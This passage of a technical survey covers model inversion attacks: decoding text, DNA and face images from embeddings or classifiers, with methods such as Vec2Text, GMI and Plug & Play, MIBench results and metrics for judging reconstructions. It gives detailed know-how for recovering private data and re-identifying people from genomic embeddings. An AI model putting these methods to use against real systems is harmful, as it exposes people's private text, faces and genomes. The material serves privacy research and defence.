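If a feature vector fits an image with a dog on the left and an image with a dog on the right equally well, the ideal decoder produces an image with two faint dogs. The blur therefore shows which details the vector does not determine. Per-input optimisation gives a sharper image, but its details may be wrong, and its pixel error was higher than the decoder's.

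The decoder recovered colours and rough positions even from the final class probabilities. Most of this information was in the small probabilities of unlikely classes, and removing the five largest scores made the reconstructions only slightly worse. A service that returns all 1,000 confidence scores may therefore reveal much more about an input than one that returns the top five.

Dosovitskiy and Brox put the cost of a single pass through the decoder at about 5 milliseconds, against 6 seconds for optimising one image. The decoder also needs training, which takes time $T$. If optimisation takes $t_o$ per input and decoding takes $t_d$, the decoder pays off after

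$$N = \frac{T}{t_o - t_d}$$

inputs. With an illustrative training time of ten hours, $N$ is 36,000 / 5.995, or about 6,000 images. An attacker with one stolen vector should optimise. With a million vectors, optimisation would take 69 days, and the decoder would finish in under twelve hours, training included.

### Text embeddings

Search engines and chatbots often store documents as embeddings in a vector database. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) combined a decoder with a search for each input. Their method, Vec2Text, writes a first guess from the embedding, computes the guess's embedding, and gives both vectors to a second model that writes a correction. For passages of 32 tokens (words or word pieces), the first guess was never exactly right, but 40.2% of passages were recovered exactly after 20 corrections and 40.6% after 50.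 Keeping several competing guesses at each of the 50 steps raised this to 92%. With a different embedding model, made by OpenAI, exact recovery fell from 60.9% for passages of about 32 tokens to 8% for passages of about 81.

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text against newer commercial models and tested it on texts of 60 to 80 characters, with at most five corrections and a single guess at a time. Ignoring capitalisation and surrounding spaces, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts exactly from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 31.6% from Mistral's model. For code snippets, the figures were 9.8% and 7.0%. Stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of" may have made the health prompts easier. A full search would probably achieve much higher rates, given how much the wider search helped in 2023.

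Vec2Text needs a new decoder for every embedding model. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) avoids this by using a language model to propose continuations and keeping those whose embeddings are closest to the target. The language model restricts the search to plausible text. Each passage takes 90 seconds on one GPU. Training Vec2Text took about two days on four GPUs, or 192 GPU-hours, so it uses less total GPU time after roughly 7,700 passages, ignoring differences between the GPUs and Vec2Text's own search time.

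However, the zero-shot method scored between 50 and 60 out of 100 on word overlap, while Vec2Text reached 96 or more on short passages. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov also report that over 80% of reconstructed company emails leaked information, but their test was weak because they asked GPT-4 only whether a reconstruction leaked "any information" about the original.

Other attacks instead reduce the amount of training data needed. *ALGEN* (2025) needs only a few leaked samples, whereas earlier decoders needed 100,000 to 5 million. The attacker trains a decoder for their own embedding model and, as *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes, learns a linear map from the victim's embedding space to that model's.

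Exact recovery is possible for text partly because text is discrete. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in standard language models, two different prompts almost surely never produce the same final vector. An attacker who has the vectors at every position can recover the prompt one token at a time, trying each token in the vocabulary until the vector at that position matches. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 50,000, this takes at most a million trials, instead of the $50{,}000^{20}$ needed to try every possible prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues leave open how to recover the prompt efficiently from the final vector alone.

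### DNA embeddings

Genomic foundation models turn DNA sequences into vectors, which institutions can share in place of the sequences. Kreuer, Ouaari and Pfeifer (2026), in *How Private Are DNA Embeddings?*, tested whether this protects privacy. For three such models, they averaged the vectors over all positions in a sequence, which removes the explicit order of the letters.

For each model, they trained one decoder with 21 to 41 million parameters. The decoder expands the averaged vector into 16 context vectors, predicts the sequence's length, and generates the sequence with six transformer layers. They trained it on 1 to 4 million stretches of the public human reference genome for each of 14 lengths, from 10 to 100 letters. The table gives the average similarity on 50,000 unseen stretches per length, with the share recovered exactly in brackets. Similarity is 1 minus the fraction of letters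 one would have to change, insert or delete, and random guessing scores 0.34 to 0.44.

| Model | 25 letters | 50 letters | 100 letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 2 | 0.997 (96.2%) | 0.929 (31.8%) | 0.665 (1.6%) |
| Nucleotide Transformer v2 | 0.979 (71.1%) | 0.875 (17.5%) | 0.675 (4.2%) |
| DNABERT-2 | 0.528 (0.2%) | 0.520 (0.1%) | 0.508 (0.0%) |

The decoders for the first two models were still improving when training stopped, so longer training would probably recover more. DNABERT-2's resistance depends partly on which layer an institution shares. In a smaller experiment with 25 letters, reconstructions from its last layer had a similarity of 0.496, compared with 0.718 from its third.

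Kreuer and colleagues tested whether a decoder trained on the reference genome had only learned to reproduce reference DNA. They used 338 DNA sequences, each 25 letters long, that contained real people's variants and did not occur in the training data. The decoder recovered 96.4% of them exactly from Evo 2 and 73.4% from Nucleotide Transformer v2.

They then tried to pick one person out of 1,000 by comparing reconstructions with each candidate's known genome. When the attacker knew where in the genome each stretch came from, and the stretches covered places where people commonly differ, 32 stretches were enough to identify the right person at least 99% of the time for Evo 2 and Nucleotide Transformer v2. DNABERT-2 needed 256. Its decoder almost never got a whole stretch right, but small amounts of information add up across many stretches. When the attacker had to work out the locations from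 the reconstructions, Evo 2 needed 64 stretches and Nucleotide Transformer v2 needed 128, while identification from DNABERT-2 stayed close to chance even with 2,048.

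## Generative priors that restrict the search to realistic images

The smoothness penalties used in feature visualisation favour general properties of photographs, so an image can satisfy them without showing a face. GMI (generative model inversion), the 2019 attack by Zhang and colleagues, replaced such hand-made rules with a generator. Later white-box attacks differ mainly in how closely the attacker adapts the generator to the target model, which also determines how much work each new target requires.

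Most of these generators come from a generative adversarial network, or GAN, in which the generator $G$ trains against a second network, the discriminator $D$, which scores how real an image looks. GMI uses a version called the Wasserstein GAN:

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[D(x)] - \mathbb{E}_z[D(G(z))]$$

The discriminator learns to give real photographs $x$ higher scores than generated ones, and the generator learns to raise the scores of its own images. The photographs need no labels.

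### One step of the search

With the generator finished, the attacker picks a class $c$ and looks for the latent vector that minimises two losses. In the form that *Confidently Wrong* gives, the objective is

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{id}}(z) + \gamma\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}(z)$$

The identity loss is low when the target model assigns $G(z)$ to class $c$, and the prior loss is low when $G(z)$ looks realistic. GMI uses $\mathcal{L}_{\text{id}} = -\log p_c(G(z))$, the cross-entropy loss used to train classifiers, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}} = -D(G(z))$. It gives the identity loss 100 times the weight of the prior loss, so $\gamma = 0.01$.

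1. The generator turns the current $z$ into an image $x = G(z)$.
2. The target model computes its confidence in class $c$, and the discriminator scores the image's realism.
3. A backward pass gives $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$, the gradient of the total loss with respect to the pixels.
4. A further backward pass through the generator converts this into $\nabla_z \mathcal{L}$, the gradient for the latent vector.
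5. The attacker moves $z$ a small distance against that gradient.

GMI takes 1,500 such steps from each of five random starting points and keeps the result with the lowest identity loss.

Step 4 is the main difference from the pixel search of 2015. By the chain rule, $\nabla_z \mathcal{L} = J^\top \nabla_x \mathcal{L}$, where the Jacobian $J$ is a table of how much each pixel changes with each number in $z$. A step of size $\eta$ therefore changes the image by approximately

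$$-\eta\, J J^\top \nabla_x \mathcal{L}$$

A 64 by 64 pixel colour image has 12,288 values, but if the latent vector has 100 numbers, the image can change in at most 100 independent directions at any point, such as a turn of the head or a wider jaw. A faint pixel pattern that would raise the confidence has almost no effect on $z$ if the generator cannot produce it.

*Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes this as filtering noise out of the gradient. The paper measures how much of the pixel gradient lies in directions the generator can produce, using the cosine of the angle between the gradient and its projection onto those directions. A score of 1 means the gradient lies entirely in those directions. For $d$ pixel values and a latent vector of $k$ numbers, a random direction scores about $\sqrt{k/d}$, or 0.09 with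 the sizes above. The gradients of ordinary face recognisers scored only slightly higher than random directions, even late in an attack, when confidence was high.

Researchers trained face recognisers to have better-aligned gradients to test whether this made them easier to attack. Raising the alignment score during training from 0.175 to 0.339 increased attack accuracy from 77.9% to 80.8%, although the recogniser became less accurate. At 0.406, attack accuracy fell to 69.7%, and the recogniser's own accuracy had dropped by almost five points. The effect is small, which makes sense because a direction that the generator can produce may be unrelated to the person's identity.

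### Adapting the generator to the target model

A generator trained only for realism might produce faces that look different to people but nearly identical in the target model's internal features. The search would then have little to go on. In its original form, GMI therefore also trains the generator to maximise a diversity term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}} = \mathbb{E}_{z_1,z_2}\left[\frac{\|F(G(z_1)) - F(G(z_2))\|}{\|z_1 - z_2\|}\right]$$

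Here $F$ is the part of the target model that computes features. Because the term depends on $F$, the attacker must train a new generator for each target. Zhang and colleagues dropped the term from GMI when they wanted to attack many networks with one generator.

A control that used the public data alone, without the target model, produced realistic faces, but its attack accuracy was 0% on all three face recognisers, against 28%, 44% and 46% for GMI. The identifying features must therefore have come from the target models. GMI can also work when the public data contain different kinds of object from the target model's training data. With a generator trained on handwritten digits from 0 to 4, it reached 80% accuracy on the digits from 5 to 9, twice the figure for the pixel search.

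KEDMI (2021) uses the target model to help train the generator. Zhou and colleagues explain that the attacker runs the public photographs through the target model and uses its confidence scores as soft labels, which give each photograph a score for several classes. A stranger whose jaw resembles person 17's might get 8% for person 17. The GAN learns from these labels as well as from the difference between real and generated images, so it learns more about the features that the target model uses. For each class, KEDMI also searches for the mean and spread of a normal distribution of latent vectors instead of a single vector.

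In PLG-MI (2023), the attacker selects the public photographs that receive the target model's highest scores for each class and labels them as members of that class. The attacker then uses these pseudo-labels to train a conditional GAN, whose generator receives a class label along with the latent vector. The search for person 17 therefore starts among faces like those of the strangers whose photographs scored highest for person 17. KEDMI and PLG-MI both require a new GAN for every target model, even when the attacker already has one for another face recogniser.

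### A distribution for each class

Wang, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Variational Model Inversion Attacks*, start from a different goal. A person looks different from one photograph to the next, so their attack, VMI, looks for a whole distribution $q(x)$ of images that is close to $p(x \mid c)$, the distribution of images of that person. They measure closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. By Bayes' rule,

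$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x \mid c)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\log p(c \mid x)\big] + \mathrm{KL}\big(q(x)\,\|\,p(x)\big) + \log p(c)$$

The last term does not depend on $q$. The first term is an identity loss averaged over the distribution, and the second is a prior loss. The derivation therefore gives a reason for the two-part objective, which earlier attacks had used without justification.

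The attacker knows neither $p(c \mid x)$ nor $p(x)$. VMI substitutes the target model's confidence for the former and the latent distribution $p(z)$ of a public generator for the latter, and gives the second term an adjustable weight $\gamma$. The best solution is then

$$q^*(z) \propto p(z)\; p_c(G(z))^{1/\gamma}$$

When $\gamma$ is very large, the attack ignores the target model and generates images of people unrelated to the target. As $\gamma$ approaches zero, the distribution shrinks to the single latent vector with the highest confidence, because the average loss cannot be lower than the loss at the best point. Wang and colleagues argue that KEDMI's normal distributions should in theory collapse the same way, since nothing in its objective preserves their spread.

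They tested normal distributions and normalising flows, which are invertible networks that reshape a simple distribution into a more complicated one. They also compared two generators, the older DCGAN and the more powerful StyleGAN. The table gives some of their results on CelebA. Diversity is the average of two measures of how much the reconstructions cover of the variation among a person's real photographs.

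| Generator | Distribution | $\gamma$ | Attack accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCGAN | normal | 0 | 24% | 0.41 |
| StyleGAN | normal | 0 | 57% | 0.60 |
| StyleGAN | normal | 0.1 | 23% | 0.70 |
| StyleGAN | flow | 0 | 58% | 0.54 |
| StyleGAN | flow | 0.1 | 39% | 0.59 |

Most of the improvement came from the better generator, which more than doubled attack accuracy, while the flow added one percentage point at $\gamma = 0$. The reconstructions stayed varied at $\gamma = 0$, even though theory predicts that their distribution collapses to a single point. The optimisation probably stopped before that happened.

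GMI reached 7% in the same experiment, compared with the 28% to 46% that Zhang and colleagues had reported on CelebA. Wang and colleagues had to write their own version of GMI, and they suggest that differences in the data split, the target model or the settings may explain the gap. Because results for two versions of the same attack can differ this much, a single low figure is weak evidence that an attack performs poorly.

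VMI can reuse its StyleGAN for a new target but has to fit new distributions for every class. This takes so long that Qiu and colleagues left VMI out of the main comparisons in their MIBench benchmark.

### Reusing a published generator

The Plug & Play attack of Struppek and colleagues uses StyleGAN2, a generator that anyone can download. Its mapping network turns a random vector $z$ into an intermediate vector $w$ of 512 numbers, and its synthesis network builds a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel image from $w$. The attacker optimises $w$ because its numbers tend to control separate features of the face more cleanly than those of $z$. At each step, the attacker crops the generated image to the face, shrinks it to the target model's input size and computes the loss.

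Plug & Play has no prior loss. Struppek and colleagues reasoned that a discriminator would pull the reconstructions towards the public photographs and away from the private ones. Adding one lowered attack accuracy on a FaceScrub model from 94.0% to 79.4%. Replacing StyleGAN2 with a BigGAN they had trained themselves, which produced visibly worse images, lowered accuracy to 57.7%. Restricting the search to images that a good generator can produce seems to be enough to keep the faces realistic.

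For a new target, the attacker does not have to train anything and at most adjusts the cropping. On another FaceScrub model, Plug & Play reached 88.5%, VMI 61.6%, GMI 13.1% and KEDMI 5.7%. Plug & Play and VMI used the same StyleGAN2, so the generator cannot explain the gap between them. The comparison is less fair to GMI and KEDMI because their GANs were designed for images of 64 by 64 pixels, and Struppek and colleagues had to add layers to them.

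An attacker who can adjust only 512 numbers cannot reconstruct some faces, whatever the loss. IF-GMI (2024) avoids this limit by optimising the features inside the generator. The attacker takes the output of an intermediate layer, changes it directly and passes the result through the remaining layers. Wang and colleagues had already noticed in early tests that searching at intermediate layers worked better than searching over latent vectors or pixels. Searching at a deeper layer gives the attacker more freedom but weakens the restriction to realistic images, and at the last layer the attacker would be searching over pixels again. IF-GMI needs no new training for a new target either.

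PPDG-MI (2024) changes the generator after a first round of attacks. The attacker keeps the reconstructions that the target model classifies consistently, treats them as stand-ins for the private data, and fine-tunes the generator to make similar faces more likely. They then attack again with the new generator and can repeat the cycle. This narrows the gap between public and private data, but the attacker has to redo the fine-tuning for every target.

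This approach risks being circular. According to *Confidently Wrong*, the attack uses the target model's outputs to choose starting points, guide the optimisation and select results. If the first round settles on the wrong face with high confidence, fine-tuning makes that face more likely in the next round.

### Diffusion priors

Since 2024, some attacks have replaced the GAN with a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise in many small steps. In training, the model sees a photograph $x_0$ mixed with random noise $\epsilon$ and learns to predict the noise:

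$$x_t = \sqrt{a_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $a_t$ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the noise increases. The model is hard to guide because the attacker's loss applies to a clean image, while the model outputs an estimate of the noise. The attacker can solve the equation for $x_0$, but at $a_t = 0.01$ any error in the predicted noise becomes about ten times larger in the image. *Turning Black Box into White Box* (2026) reports that adding constraints to the loss of an ordinary diffusion model gives poor results because of this mismatch. Its attack uses one network to predict the noise and another to predict the clean image, and applies the constraints to the second.

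Zhou and colleagues describe three other diffusion attacks. Diff-MI (2024) fine-tunes a conditional diffusion model for each target, using pseudo-labels from the target model. Unstoppable (2024) also trains a diffusion model for each target, on images that the target has labelled, and needs only the target's predicted labels. DiffMI (2026), a separate attack from Diff-MI, reconstructs faces from a face recognition system's embeddings, using a pretrained diffusion model without further training.

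MIBench includes none of these diffusion attacks, so it does not compare diffusion priors with StyleGAN2 under equal conditions. More realistic images alone would not show that a diffusion attack recovers more private information, because a better generator also produces more convincing false details.

### Why cross-entropy stalls

GMI and KEDMI use cross-entropy as their identity loss. Writing it in terms of the logits $o$ shows why it causes trouble:

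$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\log p_c = -o_c + \log \sum_j e^{o_j}, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}}{\partial o_c} = p_c - 1$$

With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the target logit is the target-class confidence $p_c$ minus one. At 50% confidence it is −0.5, and at 99% it is −0.01. The gradient on every other logit is that class's probability $p_j$, and these add up to $1 - p_c$, so they shrink just as fast. An image that reaches 99% confidence early therefore hardly changes afterwards, even if it shows the wrong face. Struppek and colleagues observed this with a poorly chosen starting face, which kept most of its original features while its confidence rose close to 1.

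Vanishing gradients are probably not the whole explanation. Struppek and colleagues used the optimiser Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradient and so should cancel much of the shrinkage. Larger steps did not solve the problem either, since some images changed no more than before and others became unrealistic.

Later attacks use losses whose gradients do not fade in this way. LOMMA, an add-on for other attacks published in 2023, uses the logit loss $-o_c$, with a constant gradient of −1 on the target logit. This loss ignores the other classes, so nothing stops a rival's logit from rising too. The margin loss in PLG-MI is the highest rival logit minus the target logit:

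$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = \max_{j \neq c} o_j - o_c$$

Its gradient is −1 on the target logit and +1 on the strongest rival, whatever the confidence.

Plug & Play uses the Poincaré loss, a distance from hyperbolic geometry. The attacker divides the logits by the sum of their absolute values to get a vector $u$, and measures its distance from a vector $v$ that has 0.9999 in position $c$ and zeros elsewhere:

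$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Poincaré}} = \operatorname{arcosh}\left(1 + \frac{2\|u-v\|^2}{(1-\|u\|^2)(1-\|v\|^2)}\right)$$

In the earlier example with logits of 5, 2 and 0, doubling the first logit lowers cross-entropy from 0.055 to 0.0004, almost its minimum of zero, while the Poincaré loss falls from 8.99 to 8.29. At a logit of 10, the gradient of the Poincaré loss with respect to the target logit is about −0.1, some 260 times larger than that of cross-entropy. The Poincaré loss keeps falling as long as the target logit grows relative to the others, even when the confidence can rise no further.

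In MIBench, Qiu and colleagues compared the four losses by running Plug & Play with an FFHQ generator against a ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub, changing only the loss. They then repeated the test with model augmentation, the other half of LOMMA. In model augmentation, the attacker trains three student networks to imitate the target model's outputs on public data, then computes the loss over the target and the students so that the reconstruction does not overfit to any one network.

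| Identity loss | Target model alone | With three student networks |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 76.9% | 94.6% |
| Margin | 81.2% | 91.8% |
| Logit | 88.6% | 94.5% |
| Poincaré | 91.3% | 90.1% |

When the attack used only the target model, the Poincaré loss beat cross-entropy by 14 points, close to the 18 points that Struppek and colleagues had found on a different network. With the students added, cross-entropy tied for first place. This may be because a student that is not yet confident still provides a useful gradient after the target model has reached 99% confidence, or because the main problem was overfitting to a single network. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations, but it shows that cross-entropy is a poor choice only in some attacks.

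### Random image transformations

At every step, Plug & Play also cuts out a random patch covering 90% to 100% of the generated image, resizes it and passes it to the target model. This serves the same purpose as the random shifts in feature visualisation.

In experiments by Struppek and colleagues, removing the random crop lowered attack accuracy only from 94.0% to 92.5%. Removing the fixed crop that matches the generated image to the private data lowered it to 84.5%.

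Peng and colleagues made transformations more effective by averaging the gradient over 50 randomly cropped, flipped and rotated copies of the image at each step. Facial features should produce similar gradients in all the copies, whereas noise partly cancels. Across three target architectures and two datasets, this raised the attack accuracy of Plug & Play by 5 to 13 points but took 1.6 to 3.1 times as long. Averaging over copies with random pixel noise raised accuracy by only 2 to 5 points, perhaps because the target models had not trained on noisy images and became less confident.

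The larger gains started from a rather low baseline. On a ResNet-18 trained on FaceScrub, Peng and colleagues measured 81.5% for plain Plug & Play and 93.8% with averaging. Struppek and colleagues had reported 95.5% for plain Plug & Play on the same architecture. Each group trained its own target models and may have used different attack settings, so averaging may partly make up for a weaker configuration.

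### Attack accuracy under common conditions

MIBench's main comparisons use FFHQ generators to attack FaceScrub models. The target models have a test accuracy of 98.2% for images of 64 by 64 pixels and 92.2% for 224 by 224. The evaluation classifiers have different architectures and take larger images, and their test accuracies are 99.3% and 94.4%, respectively.

| Attack | Training needed for a new target | 64 × 64 | 224 × 224 |
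|---|---|---|---|
| GMI | none, if generators are shared | 15.3% | 7.3% |
| GMI with LOMMA | student networks | 55.7% | 73.5% |
| KEDMI | GAN | 40.4% | 25.2% |
| KEDMI with LOMMA | GAN and student networks | 71.1% | 62.7% |
| PLG-MI | conditional GAN | 99.8% | 92.6% |
| Plug & Play | none | 84.4% | 91.3% |
| IF-GMI | none | 79.7% | 81.5% |

LOMMA raised GMI's attack accuracy on the larger images from 7.3% to 73.5% with the same target model and type of generator, so GMI's low score had come mostly from a poor search. Anyone who tested this network with GMI alone would have badly underestimated how much it leaks.

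Training a generator for each target clearly helps on small images, where PLG-MI is almost perfect. On larger images, PLG-MI leads Plug & Play by 1.3 points, which is less than the variation in the results, and its images are less realistic. The Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when two sets of images have more similar statistics, was 118 for PLG-MI and 46 for Plug & Play. An attacker who wants recognisable faces at high resolution therefore gains little from the extra training if a good public generator exists.

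The ranking also depends on the target model. MaxViT combines convolutional layers with a transformer and classifies 94.6% of FaceScrub test images correctly. Against it, Plug & Play reached 52.2%, IF-GMI 40.8% and PLG-MI 32.2%. MaxViT may leak less than the ResNet-152, or the attacks may be poorly suited to it. Researchers developed them mostly on convolutional networks, and nobody has shown that the same losses and settings suit a transformer.

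### When the public data do not match

A generator helps only if it can produce faces like the private ones. To test this, Qiu and colleagues attacked a ResNet-152 trained on 1,000 people from CelebA, first with generators based on FFHQ and then with ones based on MetFaces.

| Attack | FFHQ (photographs) | MetFaces (works of art) |
|---|---|---|
| GMI | 5.0% | 0.8% |
| GMI with LOMMA | 66.4% | 6.1% |
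| KEDMI | 17.4% | 0.2% |
| PLG-MI | 95.3% | 12.6% |
| Plug & Play | 93.6% | 46.3% |
| IF-GMI | 98.6% | 93.4% |

PLG-MI lost the most, probably because of its pseudo-labels. MetFaces has only 1,336 images, barely more than one for each of the 1,000 people under attack. The painted face that scores highest for a given person may look little like them, but the conditional GAN still learns from it. Plug & Play can only choose among faces that its generator produces from some $w$, and a MetFaces generator offers less variety. IF-GMI can reach faces outside that range because it can change features inside the generator.

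IF-GMI's result does not seem to depend on the evaluation classifier. Qiu and colleagues also measured the distance between reconstructions and real photographs in the features of a separate face recognition network trained on other data. With MetFaces, the distance rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for IF-GMI and from 0.71 to 1.07 for Plug & Play. The same researchers developed IF-GMI, so an independent replication would be useful. For Plug & Play, Struppek and colleagues independently found a similar drop on their own CelebA model, from 80.6% to 39.6%, and a smaller one on FaceScrub, from 92.7% to 73.1%.

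MetFaces differs from FFHQ in style, has about one fiftieth as many images, and includes few people with dark skin, so comparing the two does not show which difference matters most. Earlier experiments by Zhang and colleagues suggest that the number of images matters least. When they cut the public data from 1,000 people to 100, GMI's attack accuracy fell by only 6 or 7 points. When they took the public data from PubFig83, another set of celebrity photographs in which sunglasses are more common, accuracy fell from about 80% to about 50%. Rotating those photographs until the eyes were level and cropping out the background raised it to between 66% and 70%.

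These figures probably understate the problem for an attacker who starts from nothing, because the baseline scores beside them match those from an experiment in which the attacker already had a photograph of the person with the centre of the face covered.

The pattern also appears in MIBench's attacks on a classifier of 120 dog breeds. The private photographs show dogs in varied scenes, while the public ones are frontal portraits. IF-GMI reached 94.7% accuracy and Plug & Play 90.6%, but PLG-MI, the most accurate attack on small images of faces, reached only 21.6%.

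## How reconstruction quality is measured

Attack accuracy depends on an evaluation classifier trained on the same private photographs as the target model, so a reconstruction can get a perfect score without looking like the person. Other measures compare pixels, features or whole sets of images, or rely on human judgments. The attack that scores best on one measure often doesn't score best on another.

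### Pixel error and structural similarity

For a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ and an original $x$ with $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, the mean squared error (MSE) and its logarithmic version, the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), are

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}(\hat{x}_k - x_k)^2, \qquad \mathrm{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\mathrm{MSE}}$$

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small patches by their mean brightness $\mu$, their variance $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$ between them:

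$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}}+c_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}}+c_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_{\hat{x}}^2+c_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_{\hat{x}}^2+c_2)}$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero.

Squared error and structural similarity compare a reconstruction with an original, but an attack that recovers a class likeness has no original to compare with. These measures can rate a smooth blur of about the right brightness above a sharp portrait of the right person with her head turned. In CelebA experiments with 20,000 training images, Wen and colleagues found GMI's images clearly better by eye than those from DeepDream, a pixel search with smoothness penalties. Yet DeepDream scored better on both measures, with a structural similarity of 0.346 against GMI's 0.162 and a squared error of 0.041 against 0.088.

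Even when there is a definite original, pixel measures agree only moderately with people. Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*, tested this on gradient inversion, which tries to rebuild particular images. For faces, they attacked 14 networks trained on CelebA and asked five annotators per image whether the reconstruction and the original showed the same person. They ranked the networks by how often people recognised the reconstructions, and compared this ranking with the one each measure gave. The reported correlation implies that PSNR, a pixel measure, put about 71 of the 91 pairs of networks in the same order as people did, compared with about 45 expected by chance. Sun and colleagues also trained a network to measure similarity, using human judgements from four other datasets, and it matched people's order on about 77 pairs.

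### Attack accuracy

For $N$ reconstructions $\hat{x}_i$ with target classes $c_i$, and an evaluation classifier that gives class $k$ the score $E_k$,

$$\text{attack accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\arg\max_k E_k(\hat{x}_i) = c_i\Big]$$

Top-1 accuracy counts a reconstruction as a success when the evaluation classifier's top choice is the target class. Top-5 accuracy is looser and requires only that the target class be among the five highest scores. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* (2020), which introduced KEDMI, requires the evaluation classifier to be a different network from the target model. For faces, it used a recogniser trained first on a large public face dataset and then on the private data.

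The evaluation classifier must choose one of the classes it knows. With the 530 people in FaceScrub, it has no way to answer "none of these", so a reconstruction succeeds if it resembles person 17 slightly more than it resembles the other 529. It may not even need to be a face. Wen and colleagues used the 2015 pixel search to produce images that look like random noise, and their evaluation classifier assigned them to the intended classes with confidence above 0.9. Repetition doesn't lower the score either, since five copies of one successful image count as five successes. (The knowledge extraction score avoids the fixed evaluation classifier by training a new classifier on the reconstructions.)

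A classifier can still measure reconstruction quality reasonably well in some settings. On CIFAR-100, Sun and colleagues found that a classifier with 82% test accuracy ranked the attacked networks more like people did than PSNR or structural similarity did. One with 65% test accuracy did worse. But they studied gradient inversion, which searches for an image that reproduces given gradients, not one with the highest possible class score, so it probably has less opportunity than model inversion to exploit a classifier's weaknesses.

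### Distance to the nearest private image

Let $\phi(x)$ be the activations in the second-to-last layer of some network, and $D_c$ the private photographs of class $c$. The feature distance of a reconstruction is

$$\delta(\hat{x}) = \min_{x \in D_c}\|\phi(\hat{x})-\phi(x)\|_2$$

Researchers average the feature distance over all reconstructions, and a lower average is better. The result depends heavily on which network computes the features. At 224 by 224 pixels, Qiu and colleagues measured average distances of 135 for GMI, 168 for Plug & Play and 263 for IF-GMI in the evaluation classifier's features. GMI is the best of the three by this measure, although its attack accuracy is 7.3% and the others' are above 80%. This is possibly because a poor image activates few features strongly, so its feature vector is short and not far from any other.

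With FaceNet, a face recogniser trained on a separate public dataset, the distances are 1.33, 0.77 and 0.71, a much more plausible order. FaceNet never learned to tell the private classes apart, so a pattern that fools the target model lowers this distance only if it carries over to a different task. The distance can also expose a search that has gone wrong. *Confidently Wrong* reports that, against some defended models, the target model's confidence approaches its maximum while the distance to the nearest private image barely falls.

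A threshold like those used in face verification can show how many reconstructions would pass as the right person, which an average distance of 0.77 cannot. *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026), which studies the inversion of stored face embeddings, counts a reconstruction as a success if a different face recogniser gives it a high enough cosine similarity to the true face. For one recogniser, ArcFace, the threshold is 0.1051, the point at which wrong acceptances and wrong rejections were equally common on validation data. Applying a threshold to FaceNet distances would likewise give a success rate for model inversion, but a threshold set on ordinary face pairs may be too lenient for optimised images.

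### Realism and diversity

The Fréchet inception distance, or FID, compares the whole set of reconstructions with the whole set of private images. It summarises the features of each set by a mean $\nu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, usually with a network trained on ImageNet:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\nu_{\text{priv}}-\nu_{\text{rec}}\|_2^2 + \operatorname{tr}\Big(\Sigma_{\text{priv}}+\Sigma_{\text{rec}}-2\big(\Sigma_{\text{priv}}^{1/2}\,\Sigma_{\text{rec}}\,\Sigma_{\text{priv}}^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

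A low FID means that the reconstructed and real images look alike overall. But FID would not change if an attack returned every face under the wrong name. In the high-resolution tests by Qiu and colleagues, C2FMI, a 2023 black-box attack that uses StyleGAN2, had an FID of 47, about the same as Plug & Play, but its average FaceNet distance of 1.59 was the worst of the twelve attacks. In the CelebA experiment by Sun and colleagues, FID matched human judgments on only about 50 of 91 pairs.

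FID figures from different papers may also cover different sets of reconstructions. *Knowledge-Enriched Distributional Model Inversion Attacks* computes FID only on reconstructions that the evaluation classifier accepted, while Qiu and colleagues also include the rejected ones.

Diversity scores measure how much of the variation among a person's photographs the reconstructions reproduce. One family of scores uses a ball around each real photograph in feature space, extending to one of the photograph's nearest neighbours. Precision is the share of reconstructions that fall inside at least one ball, and coverage is the share of balls that contain at least one reconstruction. Density is similar to precision but counts how many balls each reconstruction falls into. Recall uses balls around the reconstructions instead, and is the share of real photographs that fall inside at least one of them.

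Recall can be misleading on its own. At high resolution, GMI had a recall of 0.76 and a precision of 0.03, while Plug & Play had a recall of 0.32 and a precision of 0.26. GMI's reconstructions are probably so scattered that the balls used to compute recall are large enough to contain most of the real photographs. PLG-MI had a recall of 0.002 despite an attack accuracy of 92.6%, which suggests that it produced nearly the same image of a person each time. All of these scores are rough because there were only five reconstructions per person.

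### Which images people choose

Qiu and colleagues also ran a study with 160 people and 60 of the FaceScrub classes. For each class, participants saw five private photographs and picked the three reconstructions that looked most like the photographs. The table compares their choices with the automatic scores for the same setting. It includes the white-box version of Mirror, a 2022 attack that uses the original StyleGAN.

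| Attack | Attack accuracy | FaceNet distance | FID | Proportion chosen by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug & Play | 91.3% | 0.77 | 46 | 0.564 |
| Mirror | 34.8% | 1.05 | 60 | 0.493 |
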